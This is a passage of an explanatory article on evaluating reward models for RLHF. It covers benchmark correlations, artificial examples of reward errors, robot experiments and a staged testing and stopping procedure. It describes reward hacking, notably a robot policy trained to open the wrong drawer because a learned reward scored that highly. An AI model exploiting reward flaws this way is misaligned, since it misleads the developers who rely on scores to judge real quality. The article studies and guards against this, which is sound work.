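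Shang and colleagues cite earlier work by Razin and colleagues showing that training progresses slowly when a policy's answers all get similar scores. GRPO partly avoids this slowdown by dividing by the spread of each group's scores, but this enlarges meaningless differences as well as real ones.

### Equal accuracy, opposite results

Imagine five answers to a prompt, from A (the best) to E (the worst), which the starting policy writes equally often. Reward model P puts A first but wrongly ranks D and E above B and C. Reward model Q ranks A to D correctly but puts E at the top. Each gets 6 of the 10 possible pairs right. With $c$ at 1, the formula gives these results:

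| Answer | True quality | Score from P | Score from Q | Share after training on P | Share after training on Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 64% | 23% |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3% | 9% |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1% | 3% |
| D | 1 | 3 | 0 | 23% | 1% |
| E | 0 | 2 | 4 | 9% | 64% |

The average quality starts at 2.0. Training on P raises it to 2.9, and training on Q lowers it to 1.3.

The result depends on the starting policy. If the policy wrote E only once in 10,000 answers and the others equally often, the average quality would start at 2.5. Training would raise it to 3.2 with P and 3.5 with Q, because Q misjudges only E, which would hardly ever appear. But if the developer cut the penalty to a tenth, E would make up about 90% of the answers with Q.

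Something similar happened in experiments by Shang and colleagues. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times each. The final judge was a gold reward model called ArmoRM, which also labelled the pairs for measuring accuracy. Two of the 13 had almost the same accuracy, but the change in gold score was often very different:

| Policy | InternLM2-1.8B (82.8% accurate) | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B (82.6% accurate) |
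|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | −1.95 | +0.39 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | −0.97 | +2.20 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | +0.22 | +0.27 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | +0.28 | +0.24 |

InternLM2 ruined the smaller Llama model but gave the OLMo model the largest gain of all 13. When a GPT model compared the Llama model's answers from before and after training, it preferred the later ones less than 1% of the time, so the damage wasn't a quirk of the gold model.

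### Errors that help

Some mistakes in a reward speed up training. Each update changes an answer's probability by roughly that probability times the answer's advantage, which here means its reward minus the policy's average reward. A common, decent answer can therefore gain probability faster than a rare, excellent one.

In one of the team's artificial examples, the best answer earns 1 and starts at a probability of 5%. A mediocre answer earns 0.8 and starts at 50%, and the rest earn −1. The first push on each answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The average is 0, so the push is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 on the best answer and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 on the mediocre one. The policy soon writes the mediocre answer almost every time and stalls there. If the reward wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the average would be −0.9. The push would then be 0.095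 on the best answer and −0.05 on the mediocre one, and the policy would go straight to the best answer.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact updates and a policy much simpler than a language model, but they also found the effect in a more realistic test. They gave a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model prompts with two added requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave one point only if the response met both.

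When one requirement was much easier at the start, half points could lead the policy to learn only that one. With the stricter reward, the policy learned both requirements in about half the runs. In the rest it learned neither, probably because it seldom met both by chance. When the requirements were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

The team also tried a version of ranking accuracy that didn't count a mistake if every rejected answer scored below the policy's average, since training makes such answers less likely anyway. This version usually predicted the gains from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains never reached 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

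### How well benchmarks predict training

The first large attempt to link a reward model benchmark to trained policies used people as the final judges. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, from 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They added 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and included 32 responses to each prompt.

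In a test of the benchmark, nine reward models each labeled the same answers to 8,000 prompts, and each set of labels was used to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. The nine trained policies and three Llama models without this training then received 12,190 blind votes on Chatbot Arena in six days. The best policy scored 1,216 and its starting model scored 1,178, which on the website's Elo scale means the policy would win about 55% of comparisons between them. Four of the nine policies, including the one trained on labels from the largest reward model (340 billion parameters), scored slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error.

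Accuracy on the human votes predicted these results best, with a correlation of 0.77. Because this figure comes from only nine reward models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, which tends to inflate the correlation of the best one. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest kinds of prompt predicted the results better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

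In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test. They scored policies on standard benchmarks, mostly ones with checkable answers, which is cheaper than asking people. RewardBench 2 itself has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B, an open model. The quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2.

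Benchmark scores were less reliable for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. The team trained Tulu with PPO using 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores went with worse policies, but reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 trained policies of similar quality. The exceptions were reward models from a different lineage than the policy. Some had started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but had different later training, and these often trained poor policies despite high benchmark scores. Reward models trained on different prompts from those used for PPO also did worse. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy model instead of using the finished reward model.

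It makes sense that the two results differ, because best-of-16 moves a policy very little, so the reward model mostly scores ordinary answers, while PPO can move it much further.

Shang and colleagues relabelled RewardBench 2 prompts with their gold model and found that reward models' accuracy on them was negatively correlated with the gains from training. With the larger Llama policy, the reward model with the highest official RewardBench 2 score gave the second-smallest gain, and the one with the lowest gave the second-largest. The order was the same with a GPT judge, which preferred the trained policy's answers 68% of the time in the first case and 77% in the second. Accuracy on prompts from the training set was more useful, so developers should at least test a reward model on the kind of prompt they plan to train with.

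Training a reward model to be more accurate can make the policies it trains worse. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared language-model judges of creative writing that reasoned before choosing between two stories with judges that answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the immediate judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. Some partly trained reasoning judges also trained better policies than the fully trained ones.

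The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. The final judge was a 32-billion-parameter gold model, which matched the order of Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories. A small follow-up with another model as judge was inconclusive.

Benchmark accuracy seems to predict training results even less well when users want different things. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, wrote pairs of generally good answers in which only one met a particular user's wishes. No reward model exceeded 76% accuracy. The team then used six of them to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model with PPO, and had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judge the results against each user's wishes. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these judgments was 0.37 for PPO and 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling.

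These correlations were higher than those of two rival benchmarks, and the paper calls them strong. But ranking six reward models at random would produce a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The Qwen judge agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, though the team had written those pairs to differ sharply. Answers from two trained policies are likely to differ much less.

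### Failures that rise along with success

Training can improve a policy's performance on the developer's main measure and still teach it something harmful. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from camera images whether the robot has succeeded. The final evaluation used the simulator's record of which drawer had moved.

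| Change after training | Robometer's reward | Simulator's true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the correct drawer | +10.2 points | +13.9 points |
| Opened only the wrong drawer | +10.9 points | +1.6 points |

The ordinary checks did not reveal this problem. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Such failures made up about 17% of all failures at the start, so they hardly affected the overall figure. The problem also appeared on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the true reward, over 120 trials for each reward.

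The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains why. With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average over all attempts. Before training, Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, and 0.32 over all attempts. Most attempts achieved nothing and scored very low, so training turned some of them into successes and others into wrong-drawer failures.

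A developer can therefore look for the problem before training by labelling a few hundred of the starting policy's attempts and averaging the scores for each kind of failure. The developer must then compare each average with the average for whatever that failure would replace. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and tended to choose a cube by its position, so picking the wrong cube mainly replaced picking the right one. The team correctly predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong, and in that arrangement wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69%.

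The check's predictions were correct in all nine of the team's studies, and seven of the predictions came before training. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It should also work for chatbots, with labels such as "flattering" or "invents a source", but only for faults that somebody has thought to label.

### A staged test

The studies above suggest testing in stages, starting with the tests that need the fewest resources. The numbers below are examples to adapt, since no single study has tested the whole procedure.

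The first stage is a best-of-n trial. The starting policy generates 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from the planned training set, and the reward model picks one answer per prompt. The developer compares these picks with randomly chosen answers, reads the highest-scoring answers, and checks the spread of scores and the average score of answers with each known fault. The 3,200 answers have a 96% chance of including a fault that appears in one answer in 1,000, but only a 3% chance of including one that appears in one answer in 100,000, so passing this stage doesn't mean that training is safe.

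The next step is a short training run with the actual starting policy, prompts and algorithm. The OLMo and Llama results show that a smaller or more convenient policy is not an adequate substitute. Pan and colleagues warn that the algorithm, the data and the way answers are sampled can all affect the result, so the developer should compare rewards under identical settings, with at least two or three runs each. The developer should also save the policy at regular intervals, because the best version may not be the last.

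A second judge then scores each saved policy. It should differ from the reward model in both its training data and the model it started from, because related models can share preferences. Shang and colleagues in effect tested this when they repeated an experiment with a different judge. The policies trained with five Skywork reward models ranked fifth to ninth out of 13 when ArmoRM was the judge, but first to fifth when the judge came from the same Skywork series. The gaps were small compared with the variation between runs, but the shift was consistent.

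Where possible, the developer should also count specific faults with a program or by hand, as Luo's team did with drawers. Detecting a rise in a fault's rate from 5% to 10% takes about 435 answers from each policy, which is practical if a program can recognise the fault.

The last stage before full training is a blind human comparison. Raters see one answer from the starting policy and one from a saved policy, in random order. They should not be the people who labelled the training data, or the policy may look good partly because it learned their tastes. If the reward came from simulated labels, a developer who wants to make claims about human labels also needs to train a policy on human labels, as in AlpacaFarm's parallel experiment.

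It helps to compare policies saved at several points in training, not only the final ones. In one of the runs by Raychev and colleagues, a policy trained by a reasoning judge that had received special training peaked at a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained by the same judge without that special training was rated 542 at that step. A developer who looked only at the end would have concluded that the special training had made the judge worse, even though the specially trained judge had produced a much better policy earlier.

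### How many human comparisons are enough

Small human tests can easily mislead. If two policies are equally good, one or the other will still win at least 55 of 100 comparisons about 37% of the time. To tell a true win rate $p$ from 50%, the usual formula for the number of votes is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a win rate of 55%, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.842 × 0.497 = 1.399. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives 783.

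| True win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | About 4,900 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

The best policy in the Chatbot Arena test beat its starting model about 55% of the time, so 783 votes per pair of models is a realistic target. The test had about 190 per pair, enough to detect a 60% win rate but not a 55% one. Frick and colleagues could make finer distinctions because they combined the votes from all the pairs, which gave each model about 2,000.

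These numbers exclude ties. If raters call 30% of pairs a tie, getting 783 votes that aren't ties will take about 1,120 comparisons. At the prices Dubois and Banerjee reported, that would cost between $340 and $1,450, which is little compared with the cost of most training runs.

The formula also assumes that the votes are independent, but votes from one rater tend to resemble each other. If each rater makes 20 comparisons and the correlation between votes from the same rater is just 0.05, the developer needs nearly twice as many votes as the formula gives. It helps to use a new prompt for every comparison and to spread the work over many raters.

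Testing several policies increases the risk of a false result. With four separate tests at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a difference by luck is about 19%. Keeping the overall risk at 5% would take about 1,110 useful votes per policy. It takes fewer votes to have the second judge narrow the choice to two candidates first. The developer should also fix the number of votes in advance, because checking the result ten times while votes come in and stopping at the first significant difference raises the risk from 5% to about 19%.

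### When to stop training

The developer should write down a stopping rule before training starts, because a rising reward makes it tempting to continue. For example, training might stop when the second judge's score hasn't improved at three checks in a row, or when any of the listed faults has become twice as common. The developer then goes back to the version that the second judge rated highest before the rule was met, and keeps it only if people prefer it to the starting policy.

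The limit on faults is needed because a score for overall quality may never fall. In the drawer experiment, success was higher at the end than at the start, so a rule based only on success could have let training continue while the robot opened the wrong drawer increasingly often. The limit on the second judge's score catches ordinary overoptimization. It doesn't have to be exact, because the peak in Gao's formulas is fairly flat.

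Choosing the highest-rated of several versions also favours one that was lucky on the test prompts. The developer should therefore use one set of prompts to choose the version and a different set to measure its win rate with people.
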